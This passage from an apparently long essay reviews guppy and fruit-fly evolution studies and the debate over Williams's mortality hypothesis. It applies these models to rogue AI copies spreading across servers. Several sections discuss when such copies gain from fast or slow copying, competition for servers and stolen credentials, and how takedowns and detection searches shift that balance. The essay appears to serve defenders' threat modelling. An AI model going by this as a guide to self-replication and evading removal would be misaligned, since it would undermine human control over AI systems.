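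Predators also leave more food for the survivors. The pools in the 2001 study held similar numbers of guppies per square metre, but guppies at high-predation sites were mostly small, while low-predation sites had more large adults. As a result, low-predation sites had about four times the weight of guppies per cubic metre of water (530 milligrams, compared with 126). Immature fish grew about 45% faster at the high-predation sites, but with so few pools the difference was not statistically significant.

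An upstream guppy therefore differs from a downstream one in three ways that could each affect when it should mature: it is less likely to die soon, its stream produces less food, and it shares that food with a greater weight of other guppies. The crowding results indirectly from the absence of predators, but the shade that limits food is unrelated to them.

Results from a simulation suggested that crowding was important. Reznick and colleagues described each environment by the growth and death rates they had measured in the wild, and each type of guppy by its age at maturity and litter size. They then placed 150 simulated fish of each type in each environment.

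| Fish from | Placed in | Populations that died out within three years | Average size of surviving populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| High predation | High predation | 4 of 20 | 97 |
| High predation | Low predation | none of 9 | over 1,000 within a year |
| Low predation | Low predation | none of 20 | 320 |
| Low predation | High predation | 15 of 20 | 11 |

In the simulation, the fast-breeding guppies did better in both environments. If low death rates were all that mattered, guppies that reached safe water should have kept breeding fast, but real guppies had repeatedly evolved to breed more slowly there. The simulation left out crowding, so its populations could grow without running short of food. A later analysis that included crowding removed the contradiction and found that the two life histories had equal fitness, each in its own environment.

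The bottom row of the table also matters for takedowns, because heavy killing can eliminate a slow-breeding population as well as change it. In the model, which did not include evolution, most populations of slow breeders died out when their death rate rose to the high-predation level.

### Crowding and the young

Bassar, Lopez-Sepulcre and colleagues (2013) tested the effects of crowding in *Experimental Evidence for Density-Dependent Regulation and Selection on Trinidadian Guppy Life Histories* by changing the number of guppies in natural pools without predators. For a month, they raised the density in some pools, lowered it in others and left the rest unchanged. Crowding limited the populations by reducing births, the survival of young fish or both, rather than by killing more adults. In theory, this kind of crowding can favour later maturity even when predators are equally likely to kill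 fish of any age.

The same group compared the two types of guppy in artificial streams. High-predation guppies had much higher fitness than low-predation ones at low density, but lost that advantage at high density. So the fast life history seems to suit the low densities that predators maintain.

The slow guppies above the falls could have evolved because fewer adults died, or because they became crowded and hungry. Both explanations predict later maturity, but they differ on when it should evolve. Reznick explains in *Guppies teach us why evolution happens* (Bernstein, 2019) that if the lower risk of being eaten is responsible, "evolution should be visible right away". If crowding is responsible, little should change until the newcomers have multiplied and eaten down their food.

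### Four new populations

Reznick, Bassar and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Eco-Evolutionary Feedbacks Predict the Time Course of Rapid Life-History Evolution* by starting four guppy populations in tributaries of the Guanapo River. All the founders came from one high-predation site downstream. Before the guppies were introduced, the tributaries had killifish but no guppies or large predators.

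The researchers raised the founders from juveniles, mated them in groups of five males and five females, and marked every fish. They put each group's females into one stream and its males into another. The females already carried the males' sperm or embryos, so both streams in a pair received the same male genes. Each month the team caught, measured and released the fish. They had about a 90% chance of catching any marked fish that was still alive. Each year they took young fish from the new populations and from the original site, bred them in the laboratory for two generations, and recorded when the males matured.

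| Stream | Year started | Founding pairs | Starting density (fish per square metre) | Delay before males matured later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper Lalaja | 2008 | 38 | 0.14 | 3 years |
| Lower Lalaja | 2008 | 38 | 0.22 | 3 years |
| Taylor | 2009 | 52 | 0.72 | 2 years |
| Caigual | 2009 | 64 | 0.88 | 2 years |

The fish were safer from the start. Averaged over the first four years, 87% of females and about 74% of males survived each month, more than at natural sites of either kind. Yet the males' age and size at maturity did not increase for two or three years. By then the populations had reached their peak densities, young fish were growing more slowly, and algae and invertebrates had become scarcer than in the guppy-free water upstream. Populations that started at a higher density peaked a year sooner, and their males also evolved a year sooner.

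The changes in the males were modest. They matured at most about 15 days later than males from the original site and were at most about 1.5 millimetres longer. Across all streams and years, the difference was larger where the guppy population had been denser in the year before the researchers collected the fish. In the second pair of streams, the difference in size was no longer statistically significant by the third year, but the difference in age at maturity still was.

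A delay in visible evolution does not by itself prove a delay in selection. Lower death rates might have favoured later maturity from the first day, with something else holding back the response. Reznick and colleagues worked through the possibilities, of which three deserve attention:

- The useful gene variants might have been rare at first, so that evolution was too slow to detect until they spread. In that case, inherited variation in male size should have grown over the first three years. In the one stream with a full family tree, it fell slightly, from 0.35 to 0.26.
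- The founding populations might have been so small that chance swamped selection. But chance would not be expected to push all four streams in the same direction, or to push harder where there were more fish.
- The founders might have been so badly suited to safe water that small improvements made little difference to them. But badly suited fish should have multiplied slowly at first, and these grew in number at once, by about 6% a month in three streams and almost 25% in the fourth.

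The experiment also partly addresses the role of shade. Travis and colleagues report that the team had thinned the forest canopy over one stream in each pair to let in more light. Males evolved later maturity in all four streams, including the two brighter ones. Shade would also have affected the fish from their first day, so it does not explain the delay.

Later genetic evidence supports the timing. In the stream with the family tree, the inherited component of male size rose only after the population had become very dense, in the third year. DNA from fish caught in 2013 showed similar changes in one region of chromosome 15 in all four populations, with strong statistical signs of selection in three.

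The main weakness is that density and time rose together, so anything else that built up over two or three years could produce the same pattern. The one-year difference between the pairs helps to separate density from time, but it is a single comparison between two pairs of streams that also started in different years. All four populations came from a single source, and the published results cover only males. In the earlier transplants, females took at least three years longer than males to change.

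### Which ages does crowding hurt?

The crowding explanation works only if crowding reduces births or kills the young. If crowding only kills adults, it gives no reason to delay maturity. Travis and colleagues checked this in the same four streams, using 103 months of censuses. As the weight of guppies per square metre rose, the number of new recruits per female fell in all four populations. Adult survival did not fall in any of them, and in some it rose. Three of the four populations showed clear signs that crowding was limiting their numbers.

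The results of the most recent field experiment match only in part. In 2018, De Bona and colleagues worked in the Taylor and Caigual streams, nine years after the introductions there. At each of three sites, they removed 40% to 62% of the guppies from one pool, raised the density of another to between 128% and 163% of its original level, and left a third unchanged. After 20 to 38 days, crowding had reduced recruitment and growth, as expected, but also female survival. They cite an earlier density experiment in which crowding also raised adult deaths.

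The two sets of results may be compatible. Suddenly adding strangers to a pool could hurt adults in a way that gradual population growth does not, and Travis and colleagues had warned that short experiments can produce larger changes than a population normally experiences. The long censuses are better evidence about the conditions in which the males evolved. Still, deaths among adult females would weaken the case for delay, at least when crowding is sudden.

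De Bona and colleagues also saw how crowding affects young guppies. When a pool filled up, large fish tended to stay where they were, while small fish tended to move to another part of the pool and then grew more slowly. The large fish seem to hold the best feeding places. Being large is an advantage in itself in such a population, and a guppy that delays breeding has more time to grow.

### Ageing

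The guppy results contradicted George Williams's hypothesis about senescence. Reznick and others published the main result in *Nature* in 2004, and Reznick, Bryant and Holmes (2005) analysed the same fish further in *The Evolution of Senescence and Post-Reproductive Lifespan in Guppies (Poecilia reticulata)*. The researchers took guppies from one high-predation and one low-predation site in each of two river systems, the Yarra and the Oropuche. They bred the fish for two generations in the laboratory, then kept females on high or low rations, without predators, and followed them until they died.

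On Williams's reasoning, the high-predation fish should have deteriorated sooner. On most measures they did the opposite:

| Measure | High-predation guppies compared with low-predation guppies |
|---|---|
| Age at first litter | younger |
| Death rate throughout life | lower |
| Median lifespan | longer |
| Number of young produced throughout life | higher |
| Loss of fertility with age | slower |
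| Time between first and last litter | longer |
| Time alive after the last litter | no difference |

The exception in the 2004 paper was swimming performance, which declined earlier in the high-predation fish. Reznick told *Science News* that "the classical theory is incomplete".

As the guppies aged, their death rates rose and their fertility fell, and about 60% of the females probably outlived their ability to breed. But the predicted difference in ageing between populations did not appear. The results also undermine the familiar view that animals either breed early and die young or breed late and live long. High-predation guppies bred earlier, bred more and lived longer, so early reproduction and rapid ageing did not evolve together. These guppies may still have disadvantages that don't show up in a laboratory tank, where they get regular meals and don't face a crowd of competitors.

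### Deaths or density?

The guppy experiments show that a change in predation can change the inherited pace of life within a few years. The evidence is unusually strong for a claim about life histories in the wild. Guppies evolved later maturity in both early transplants and all four later ones, and the laboratory breeding makes it hard to attribute this to diet or upbringing.

Biologists are less certain how much of the change comes from the deaths. The 1990 paper attributed it to the ages at which predators kill, but Reznick told Sridhar that this part "didn't hold up". He now thinks that slow guppies evolve above the falls because they are crowded and short of food. The 2019 paper calls density the dominant influence, but it concludes only that lower mortality was not the sole cause and accepts that both could act together. *Long-term mark-recapture studies of guppies*, an earlier follow-up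 to the 1996 work, also treated deaths from predators as a plausible cause, but noted that death rates and growth rates vary together too closely to separate.

The evidence now favours density as a larger influence than deaths from predators on the males of the Guanapo streams. The evidence is weaker for females, and weaker still for what happens when predators arrive in a crowded stream. None of these field experiments varied deaths and density independently for long enough to see evolution. A decisive test would remove the predators and then keep thinning the guppies at random, so that the survivors stayed well fed. If the guppies still evolved later maturity, this would show that lower predation matters even without crowding.

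If density is the main cause, takedowns would favour fast copying mostly where they reduce competition, for example by leaving more servers for the surviving copies. A rogue AI that had only begun to spread would already have plenty of free servers, so like the first guppies above the falls, it could gain from copying early even if nobody was trying to take it down.

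## What happens when every age is killed at the same rate?

Predators in Trinidad raised the death rate of guppies by about the same amount at every size, and takedowns might similarly remove rogue AI copies at the same rate at every age. Suppose every copy, new or old, has a 7% chance of removal each day. If the population is growing freely, these takedowns favour neither fast nor slow copying. De Vries, Galipaud and Kokko (2023), in *Extrinsic mortality and senescence*, call this the null result. Many people would instead expect takedowns to favour fast copying, because few copies would live long enough to benefit from delaying it. The null result can fail once a population becomes crowded, and biologists have argued for three decades about the consequences.

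### The proof

The null result follows from the Euler–Lotka equation, 1 = Σ λ⁻ˣ · *l*ₓ · *b*ₓ. Suppose defenders start removing copies at random, and a fraction *p* of the copies that would have survived each time step still survive it. To reach age *x*, a copy now has to escape removal *x* times, so its chance of getting there falls from *l*ₓ to *p*ˣ*l*ₓ. If λ′ is the new growth factor, then

1 = Σ (λ′)⁻ˣ · *p*ˣ · *l*ₓ · *b*ₓ = Σ (λ′/*p*)⁻ˣ · *l*ₓ · *b*ₓ.

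This is the original equation with λ′/*p* in the place of λ. The original equation has only one positive solution, so λ′/*p* must equal λ, which means that

λ′ = *p*λ.

The takedowns multiply every type's daily growth factor by the same number, whatever its schedule, so they don't change which type grows fastest. With a 7% daily risk, that number is *p* = 0.93, the chance of surviving the day. A lineage that grew by 50% a day now grows by about 40%, and one that grew by 40% now grows by about 30%.

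Dańko, Burger and colleagues (2018), in *Extrinsic Mortality Can Shape Life-History Traits, Including Senescence*, give the same proof in terms of the growth rate *r*, the natural logarithm of λ. If an outside cause adds a constant hazard τ (a risk of death per unit of time) at all ages, *r* falls by exactly τ for every type, so the order of their growth rates doesn't change.

In the earlier example, the early copier makes 4 copies at age 1, the late copier makes 12 at age 2, and each then stops. If survival is *s* in both time steps, the early copier's growth factor is 4*s* and the late copier's is √(12*s*²), or about 3.46*s*.

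| Survival in each step (*s*) | Early copier's λ | Late copier's λ | Early λ divided by late λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.60 | 3.12 | 1.155 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.73 | 1.155 |
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 1.04 | 1.155 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.155 |

However severe the takedowns are, the ratio of early to late copiers rises to a little over four times its starting value after ten steps. Even in the last row, where both types are dying out, the early copier dies out more slowly.

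Killing every age at the same rate doesn't change which lineage grows faster, because every copy alive two steps from now comes from a line that has survived two steps of takedowns. In a late lineage, one copy survives both steps. In an early lineage, a parent survives the first and its offspring survives the second. The odds of survival are the same in both cases, so only the number of copies matters. Two generations of early copying yield 4 × 4 = 16 copies before any losses, while one round of late copying yields 12. A late copier that made 17 copies would outgrow the early one at every value of *s*.

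The proof requires every type to face the same risk. If slow copiers were harder to find, for example, their *p* would be higher and takedowns could change the ranking.

### Why late offspring count for less

The null result is surprising because a long life seems more useful where death is rare. De Vries and colleagues explain the result with an imaginary bat and mouse that differ only in survival. Both have five young at a time. In each species, a fast type breeds once and dies, while a slow type breeds a second time if it survives.

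| | Mouse | Bat |
|---|---|---|
| Survival to each breeding | 20% | 60% |
| Lifetime output, breeding once | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Lifetime output, breeding up to twice | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Gain in lifetime output | 20% | 60% |
| Growth factor, breeding once | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Growth factor, breeding up to twice | 1.17 | 3.51 |
| Gain in growth factor | 17% | 17% |

Judged by lifetime output, the second breeding is worth three times as much to the bat as to the mouse, because the bat is three times as likely to live to it. But the bat population also grows three times as fast, which makes late offspring less valuable. It multiplies by 3.51 in each step, so a pup born one step earlier founds a lineage 3.51 times as large as its younger sibling's. For the mice, the ratio is only 1.17. So if both animals live to breed again, the bat's second litter is worth a third as much, relative to its first, as the mouse's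 is. This exactly cancels the bat's better odds of survival, and both species gain 17%.

Heavy mortality leaves fewer parents alive to breed late, but it also slows population growth, which makes breeding late less of a disadvantage. The intuition that a dangerous life favours early breeding is based only on the first effect.

### When crowding blocks births

No population can grow forever. As it fills its surroundings, birth rates fall or death rates rise. Biologists call this density dependence. If numbers level off, the established type's growth factor is 1, and population growth no longer makes late offspring count for less than early ones. Whether the null result still holds depends on which births or deaths change to stop growth.

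Suppose first that crowding makes some attempts at reproduction fail and affects all types equally. Let *f* be the fraction that succeed. The established type's numbers are steady when *f* times its lifetime output equals 1. A rare newcomer faces the same *f*, so it increases if its lifetime output is higher. Day and Abrams (2020), in *Density Dependence, Senescence, and Williams' Hypothesis*, credit the general proof of this to Mylius and Diekmann (1995).

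The contest between the two copiers now turns on lifetime output, which is 4*s* for the early one and 12*s*² for the late one.

| Survival in each step (*s*) | Early copier's lifetime output | Late copier's lifetime output | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.60 | 9.72 | late |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 3.00 | late |
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 1.08 | early |
| 0.27 | 1.08 | 0.87 | early |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.48 | neither |

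At *s* = 0.5, a population of early copiers levels off when half of all attempts fail. A late copier that enters this population leaves 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 new copies on average, so its lineage grows and takes over. If takedowns then reduce *s* to 0.3, early copiers can invade the population of late copiers and replace it. Killing every age at the same rate has therefore changed which type wins, as Williams's hypothesis would predict.

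The early copier wins only in the narrow range where *s* is between 0.25 and 0.33. Below 0.25, both types die out. If the late copier made more than 16 copies, it would win at every *s* that let either type survive. So in this example, takedowns favour fast copying only when they are almost heavy enough to wipe out the population.

Crowding that kills newborns or drives them away has the same mathematical effect as crowding that prevents births, because in both cases fewer young join the population. This fits what happened to guppies in the Guanapo streams, where males evolved later maturity only after the new populations had filled up.

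### When crowding kills

Suppose crowding lowers survival by the same proportion at every age and leaves births alone. A population of early copiers levels off when total survival, from takedowns and crowding combined, is 0.25 per step. If takedowns alone would leave 50% alive, crowding has to kill half of those. If takedowns leave only 30% alive, the population is smaller and crowding kills just one in six of the rest. Total survival is 0.25 in both cases, so heavier takedowns do not change a copy's chance of reaching any given age. Late copiers would have a growth factor of 0.87 in this population, so they would disappear.

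*Density-dependence interacts with extrinsic mortality in shaping life histories* (Dańko, Burger and Kozłowski, 2017) calls this full compensation, because deaths from crowding fall by as much as other deaths rise. The null result therefore holds even in a population of constant size, as long as crowding kills all ages at the same rate.

Heavier mortality at every age can favour slower lives if crowding kills mainly older individuals. For example, asexual animals might have 0.7 young a year on average from age one onwards, in a place where crowding kills only adults. If outside causes spare 90% of animals at every age, adults accumulate until only 37% survive each year, the rate at which each animal just replaces itself. When the share spared by outside causes then drops to 60%, fewer young reach adulthood, crowding eases, and the population levels off where 58% of adults survive each year.

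Adults now live longer, even though outside causes kill more animals of every age. A type that skipped its first year of breeding would once have needed to produce 2.7 times as many young in each later year to make up for the loss, but now it needs to produce only 1.7 times as many.

### Ten simulated populations

De Vries and colleagues tested how general these three outcomes are by simulating ten kinds of crowding. In each, a slow type that never ages competed with a fast type that has more offspring but whose risk of death rises steeply with age. They found the fewest offspring the slow type needed to win, then raised the death rate from outside causes for both types. If the slow type then needed more offspring to win, the added deaths favoured fast lives.

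| What crowding reduces | Versions simulated | What heavier mortality favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Survival at every age | 90% of all individuals die when numbers pass a limit; the same cull strikes at random, more often at high density; survival falls steadily as density rises | neither type |
| Survival of adults | the oldest die until numbers fall below a limit; the same removal strikes at random; adult survival falls steadily | the slow type |
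| Births or the arrival of young | breeding stops above a limit; breeding fails at random, more often at high density; births fall steadily; young survive only if they find an empty territory | the fast type |

All the versions within a row agreed, so the result depended on whom crowding harmed, not on whether it acted steadily or in sudden crashes. The researchers found the same three patterns when they replaced their model of ageing with one based on the build-up of cancer mutations. They caution that ten examples are not a proof, and each simulation had only two competing types.

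These simulations concern ageing more than the timing of reproduction, since both types start to breed at the same age. The 2017 model by Dańko and colleagues is more relevant to AI copies because it lets age at maturity evolve. Animals in the model divide their resources between growth, repairs and reproduction, and larger adults have more young. The researchers looked for the strategy that no other could displace, then raised mortality equally at all ages.

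| What crowding reduces | Age at maturity under heavier mortality | Share of resources spent on repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Births, equally at all ages | earlier | smaller |
| Survival, equally at all ages | no change | no change |
| Survival, mainly of the young | earlier | smaller |
| Survival, mainly of the old | later | larger |
| Resources gained, equally at all ages | later | smaller |
| Resources gained, mainly by the young | earlier | smaller |

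The fifth row is a complication because maturity and repair respond in opposite ways. Deaths thin the population and leave each survivor with more food. An animal that keeps growing can then become much larger, and its extra offspring outweigh the added risk of dying before it breeds. So a population can mix "slow" and "fast" traits, moving towards later breeding and quicker ageing at once.

The last row resembles the crowded guppy streams, where small fish grew slowly. It correctly predicts that guppies should mature earlier where predators keep numbers down, but it does not explain why guppies from dangerous streams also aged more slowly in the laboratory. Dańko and colleagues considered whether crowding that mainly kills older fish could be the reason. Their model produced slightly slower ageing, but also later maturity. Guppies from dangerous streams mature earlier, so this kind of crowding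 cannot explain both results by itself.

Crowding can affect only the young, affect all ages equally, or fall somewhere in between. The more evenly it kills across ages, the less outside mortality influences life histories. Dańko and colleagues argue that perfectly even crowding is probably rare in nature, so outside mortality should often have an influence.

### The dispute over Williams's hypothesis

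Nettle (2022), in *Live fast and die young (maybe)*, calls it "a well-kept secret" that evolutionary biologists disagree about whether Williams's argument was correct. Much of the published dispute is about ageing, but the same mathematics applies to the timing of reproduction.

Peter Abrams worked out most of the answer in a 1993 paper. As Day and Abrams summarise it, raising mortality equally at all ages has no effect on selection for ageing in a freely growing population. In a population of steady size, it speeds up ageing if crowding reduces births equally at all ages, and has no effect if crowding reduces survival equally at all ages. Other forms of crowding can have more complicated results.

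Hal Caswell's 2007 paper seemed to contradict this by concluding that extra mortality does not alter selection if neither the mortality nor the effect of crowding depends on age. Day and Abrams trace the disagreement to a definition. Caswell counted crowding as independent of age only if it reduced every entry in the population's table of birth and survival rates by the same proportion, which is equivalent to reducing survival alone. This definition excludes crowding that reduces only births, even if it reduces them equally for parents of all ages.

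In 2018 da Silva defended Williams by arguing that a population's average growth must be close to zero over evolutionary time, because no population can grow or shrink indefinitely. Growth then doesn't reduce the value of late offspring, so heavier mortality should favour faster ageing. Day and Abrams object that da Silva assumed zero growth without including the crowding that causes it. If crowding kills all ages equally, heavier mortality no longer favours faster ageing, so da Silva's conclusion is not general. But da Silva did let births rise to make up for the extra deaths, which amounts to assuming that crowding acts on births. The conclusion is correct in that case.

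Moorad, Promislow and Silvertown (2019) wrote in *Evolutionary Ecology of Senescence and a Reassessment of Williams' 'Extrinsic Mortality' Hypothesis* that formal theory shows Williams's prediction to be wrong. They proved a broader version of the null result, covering selection on any trait, and argued that extra mortality matters only if it falls more heavily on some ages than others. In response to da Silva, they pointed out that even stable populations rise and fall continually, and cited models of fluctuating populations in which equal mortality across ages still had no effect.

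Moorad and colleagues also had to explain why animals with wings, shells or poison often live long, as Williams had predicted. They suggest that such defences may protect adults more than young, and that this difference, rather than low mortality overall, favours a long life. Their example is the ocean quahog, a clam that can live for more than 500 years. As few as 2% of adults die each year, but often hardly any young clams survive to adulthood. This alternative is plausible, but for most of the species they list, nobody has measured deaths at each age well enough to test it.

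Day and Abrams replied with a counterexample. They imagined an organism with at most two breeding seasons and a limited capacity to survive winter, which it divides between its first winter (a share *x*) and its second (1 − *x*). Outside causes spare a fraction *p* of individuals in each winter. Without crowding, it has one offspring in its first season and nine in its second. If the population grows freely, the best *x* is 0.6 whatever the value of *p*. If crowding reduces births equally at both ages, the best value becomes

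*x* = 1/2 + 1/(18*p*).

Heavier mortality means a lower *p*, so the organism should put more into surviving its first winter and less into surviving its second. Selection changes even though neither the deaths nor the crowding depends on age, which refutes the claim that only age-specific mortality can matter. But the effect is very small in this example. When *p* falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the best *x* rises only from 0.562 to 0.569.

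Day and Abrams also rejected the argument about fluctuating populations. The Euler–Lotka equation applies to populations that stay level or change at a constant rate, so they argued that it cannot show what happens when numbers never stop fluctuating. Later simulations by de Vries and colleagues help address that case, because several of the simulated populations crashed repeatedly and still followed the three patterns.

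Silvertown, Moorad and Promislow (2020), in *George C. Williams' problematic model of selection and senescence*, answered that both sides were correct under their own definitions of extrinsic mortality. Suppose a trapper removes a fifth of the animals of every age, and the survivors have more young because there is more food. Both sides would predict the same evolution but describe the change differently. Day and Abrams would call it an increase in extrinsic mortality because they look at what the trapper did, while Silvertown and colleagues would call it an increase in both mortality and fertility because they look at the rates after the survivors have benefited from reduced crowding.

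De Vries and colleagues illustrate the problem with a thought experiment about fruit flies. A researcher kills extra flies in one population, but the survivors live longer because they have less competition, so the total death rate returns to its original level and ageing does not evolve. One could conclude that extrinsic mortality has no effect on ageing, or that the experiment failed because it never raised the total death rate. De Vries and colleagues see merit in both views.

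A fruit-fly experiment by Stearns and colleagues in 2000 avoided this problem by keeping density constant. After 50 generations of heavier or lighter culling, the populations had evolved lifespans that differed by 7%. But the researchers culled adults and not larvae, so Moorad and colleagues count the result as an effect of age-specific mortality, and it does not settle the dispute.

Biologists still disagree about Williams. Silvertown and colleagues think biologists should stop testing his 1957 hypothesis, because Hamilton's mathematical theory covers more cases and shows that deaths among the young matter, which Williams had denied. Day and Abrams had defended his reasoning in an earlier letter, arguing that he correctly saw that a low chance of reaching old age reduces the value of surviving at that age.

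André and Rousset (2020) conclude in *Does extrinsic mortality accelerate the pace of life?* that mortality can speed up or slow down life histories by changing how strongly individuals compete in crowded populations, not by leaving them too little time to breed. They are right that a short life expectancy alone is not enough to speed up life histories. But in the example of the two copiers, the late copier loses at *s* = 0.3 because too few of its copies reach age 2. Crowding matters because it removes the effect of population growth that would otherwise cancel this disadvantage.

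Little disagreement remains about the mathematics. English and Nakagawa (2023), in *Getting old gracefully, and risk of dying before getting there*, suggest that biologists could stop arguing over the 1957 paper and measure how crowding works in real populations. Jaimes‐Nino and Oettler (2025), in *The pace and shape of ant ageing*, already frame the question this way. They note that young ant queens die at high rates while queens with established colonies seldom die, and they expect slow lives to evolve as a result.

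Such measurements are still scarce. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the many species that fit Williams's prediction are indirect evidence that crowding usually harms the young. That is reasonable, but it infers the cause from the pattern the cause is supposed to explain. The long guppy censuses are better evidence because they show directly that crowding reduced the number of new recruits but not adult survival.

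### How would crowding affect rogue AI copies?

No one has measured crowding in a population of rogue AIs, so applying these models to them is inference. While a lineage is small and suitable servers are plentiful, it should grow almost freely and the null result should roughly hold. Takedowns that strike all copies equally would then not affect whether early or late copying wins. They could still be well worth carrying out, because a 7% daily risk of removal would turn a lineage that grows by 5% a day into one that shrinks by about 2% a day.

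Later, the lineage might run short of hosts or of credentials, such as stolen passwords and cloud accounts. Crowding would then block births, because copies that already had a server would keep it while new ones would struggle to find one. Patient copiers would still have an advantage under light takedowns if they produced more copies over their lives, but heavier takedowns could shift the advantage to fast copiers.

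A takedown can either leave the server open to another copy or secure it. In the simple model, securing servers makes the population smaller but does not affect which schedule wins, because it blocks the same proportion of every type's attempts. This would no longer hold if late copiers used their extra time to find servers that others had missed.

Thousands of copies might also attract attention that a handful could escape, leading a security firm to publish a way of detecting them all. If defenders then removed new and old copies alike, crowding would reduce survival at every age. Routine takedowns would keep numbers down and make these mass removals rarer, without favoring faster or slower copying.

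The outcome would be different if a large population of rogue AIs led defenders to search mainly through long-running accounts. On their own, these searches favour early copying. But additional takedowns at all ages would shrink the population and make the searches less frequent, which could make waiting safer and favour slower copying.

Copies might also compete for income, for example by offering the same online services. Takedowns would then raise the survivors' earnings. By analogy with the animals that gained more food, a copy might do better to save for longer and set up several copies at once. This case is the most speculative because it assumes that extra savings bring a large enough return to justify the risk of waiting.

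Defenders could look for signs of which kind of crowding they face by comparing how often attempts to set up new copies succeed, and how long copies of different ages last, before and after a sustained increase in takedowns. If attempts succeeded more often while the risk of removal stayed higher at every age, that would suggest that crowding blocks births, and fast copiers might gain. If the risk of removal soon returned to its old level at every age, the extra takedowns would have had little lasting effect on birth or death rates at any age.

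## What happens when some individuals are easier to kill than others?

The null result holds only if every type faces the same risk at every age, and few predators kill that evenly. Paul Williams and Day (2003), in *Antagonistic Pleiotropy, Mortality Source Interactions, and the Evolutionary Theory of Senescence*, cite field studies in which wolves posed the greatest danger to very young, very old and debilitated prey. Disease can be selective too. In an experiment they describe, 64-week-old mice got sick sooner and more severely from a yeast infection than 6-week-old mice did. Biologists use the term condition-dependent mortality for deaths from an outside cause that strikes weak or conspicuous individuals more often than others.

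Some killing is probably close to random. Mites that eat nematodes (tiny roundworms) swallow them like spaghetti, and Chen and Maklakov (2013), in *The worm that lived*, suspect that a worm's condition makes little difference to its chances of survival. Williams and colleagues report mixed results from a comparison of wild and captive mammals. Ageing made grassland predators and their prey more vulnerable to outside hazards, but in the other species deaths rose with age because the animals' bodies failed.

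When weaker individuals are more likely to be killed, the evolutionary effect depends on why they are weaker. If weakness comes with age and no inherited trait can delay it, the killing adds deaths among the old, which favours early reproduction, but if better upkeep can delay the weakness, the same killing favours better upkeep.

### When wear becomes deadly

Peter Abrams pointed out in 1993 that many deaths biologists call extrinsic probably depend on the victim's condition. He suggested that slower ageing should evolve wherever the signs of ageing make an animal much easier to kill. Caleb Finch had similarly suggested in 1990 that even mild damage to a bird's joints or bones could greatly raise its risk of dying, so selection against such damage would be strong. He offered this as an alternative to George Williams's view that birds live long because flight keeps them out of danger.

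Neither Abrams nor Finch worked the idea out in detail. Williams and Day did so with a model in which the death rate at any age has four parts:

death rate = *h* + *ad* + *gc* + *bdc*

- *h* is the hazard that strikes at random.
- *d* is the strength of a hazard that is worse for individuals in poor condition, such as the number of predators. The term *ad* is the risk it poses even to an individual in perfect condition.
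- *c* is the wear that an individual has accumulated, and *gc* is the risk that wear poses by itself.
- *bdc* is the extra risk that arises because predators catch worn individuals more easily.

Each additional unit of wear raises the death rate by *g* + *bd*. If *g* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.02, the increase is 0.03 when *d* is 1 and 0.07 when *d* is 3, so tripling the number of predators more than doubles the effect of wear on the death rate.

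More predators also mean that fewer individuals live long enough to wear out, which makes wear matter less. The increase in the penalty tends to be the stronger effect at early ages, when most individuals are still alive to suffer it. At late ages, few are left, so the classical effect of reduced survival tends to be stronger.

Williams and Day applied the model to a trait such as activity. A more active animal finds more food and has more young at one age, but the activity causes damage that appears later. In their numerical examples, animals lived through up to ten age classes and gained the benefit in the first. The effect of a stronger condition-dependent hazard depended on the numbers they chose. With some numbers it favoured more deterioration, and with others less, whatever the age at which the damage began. With a third set, it favoured less deterioration if the damage began by the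 sixth age class and more if it began later.

Williams and colleagues expect the mixed result to be common and call it "more abrupt" senescence, in which animals stay in good condition for longer and then decline steeply. The classical prediction is more likely to hold when the damage comes long after the benefit, when the animals already age quickly, or when many of them die at random anyway. In these cases few animals live to suffer the damage, so a larger penalty for it has little effect. Crowding makes the outcome even harder to predict, and their table of expected outcomes gives no single direction for condition-dependent deaths in a crowded population.

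More abrupt ageing would help explain why guppies from dangerous streams lived longer in the laboratory but lost their swimming ability earlier. Selection would have kept them good at escaping while young, even if that left them in worse condition later in life. However, Williams and Day already knew of an early result on escape ability when they published the model, so the model's fit with the guppies is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

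Williams and colleagues also describe a field comparison of two wild guppy populations in streams with few predators. One population descended from fish that researchers had moved out of a dangerous stream in 1981, and its females began to age earlier and aged faster than females in the other. George Williams would have predicted this, but it is contrary to the laboratory result. Guppies may therefore age differently in a stream and in a tank.

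### Random and selective killing in the laboratory

The most direct test used *Caenorhabditis remanei*, a relative of *C. elegans* with separate males and females. Chen and Maklakov kept eight populations under a high death rate and eight under a low one. At each rate, they killed worms at random in four populations and by heat shock in the other four, so worms that tolerated heat were more likely to survive. The heat shock was severe for the high death rate and mild for the low one. After 12 generations, they stopped the killing for a couple of weeks to let direct effects of the treatment fade, then measured lifespan.

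Heavy random killing led to shorter lives in the worms, as the simple link between mortality and pace predicts, but heavy killing by heat led to longer lives at the same death rate. Between the second and seventh generations, the worms also became better at surviving heat shock, especially where the shocks were severe.

The long-lived worms did not reproduce less. Females from the severe heat treatment had slightly more offspring in mid-life, and more in total, than females from populations with light random killing. Males had about the same reproductive success. Chen and Maklakov suggest that resistance to stress may have few drawbacks when food is plentiful and there are no predators or infections, and that drawbacks might appear elsewhere. Heat-shock proteins, which protect cells from heat damage, may also slow the production of other proteins and so slow ageing.

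This experiment is strong evidence that the same death rate can push lifespan in opposite directions. It is weaker evidence about the timing of reproduction, because the reported results cover lifespan, fertility and heat resistance, but not age at maturity. The result also depends on a link between resisting the cause of death and living longer, and Chen and Maklakov note that resistance to some kinds of stress does not go with a long life.

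The fruit-fly experiment by Stearns and colleagues, in which flies evolved shorter lives under heavier culling of adults, tested only random killing. *Life-History Correlates of Evolution Under High and Low Adult Mortality* (Gasser, Kaiser and colleagues, 2000) examined what else had changed. Under heavy mortality, the flies had evolved to develop faster and lay more eggs early in life, as theory predicts. Body size, growth rate and the number of egg-producing tubes in the ovaries had also changed. Metabolic rate, activity, relative fat content and resistance to starvation or drying out had changed little or not at all.

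These flies fit the simple link well and are better evidence than the nematodes about the pace of reproduction. But the researchers killed at random and kept density constant, and neither is common in nature. Because they culled only adults, even the basic age-specific theory predicts faster reproduction here.

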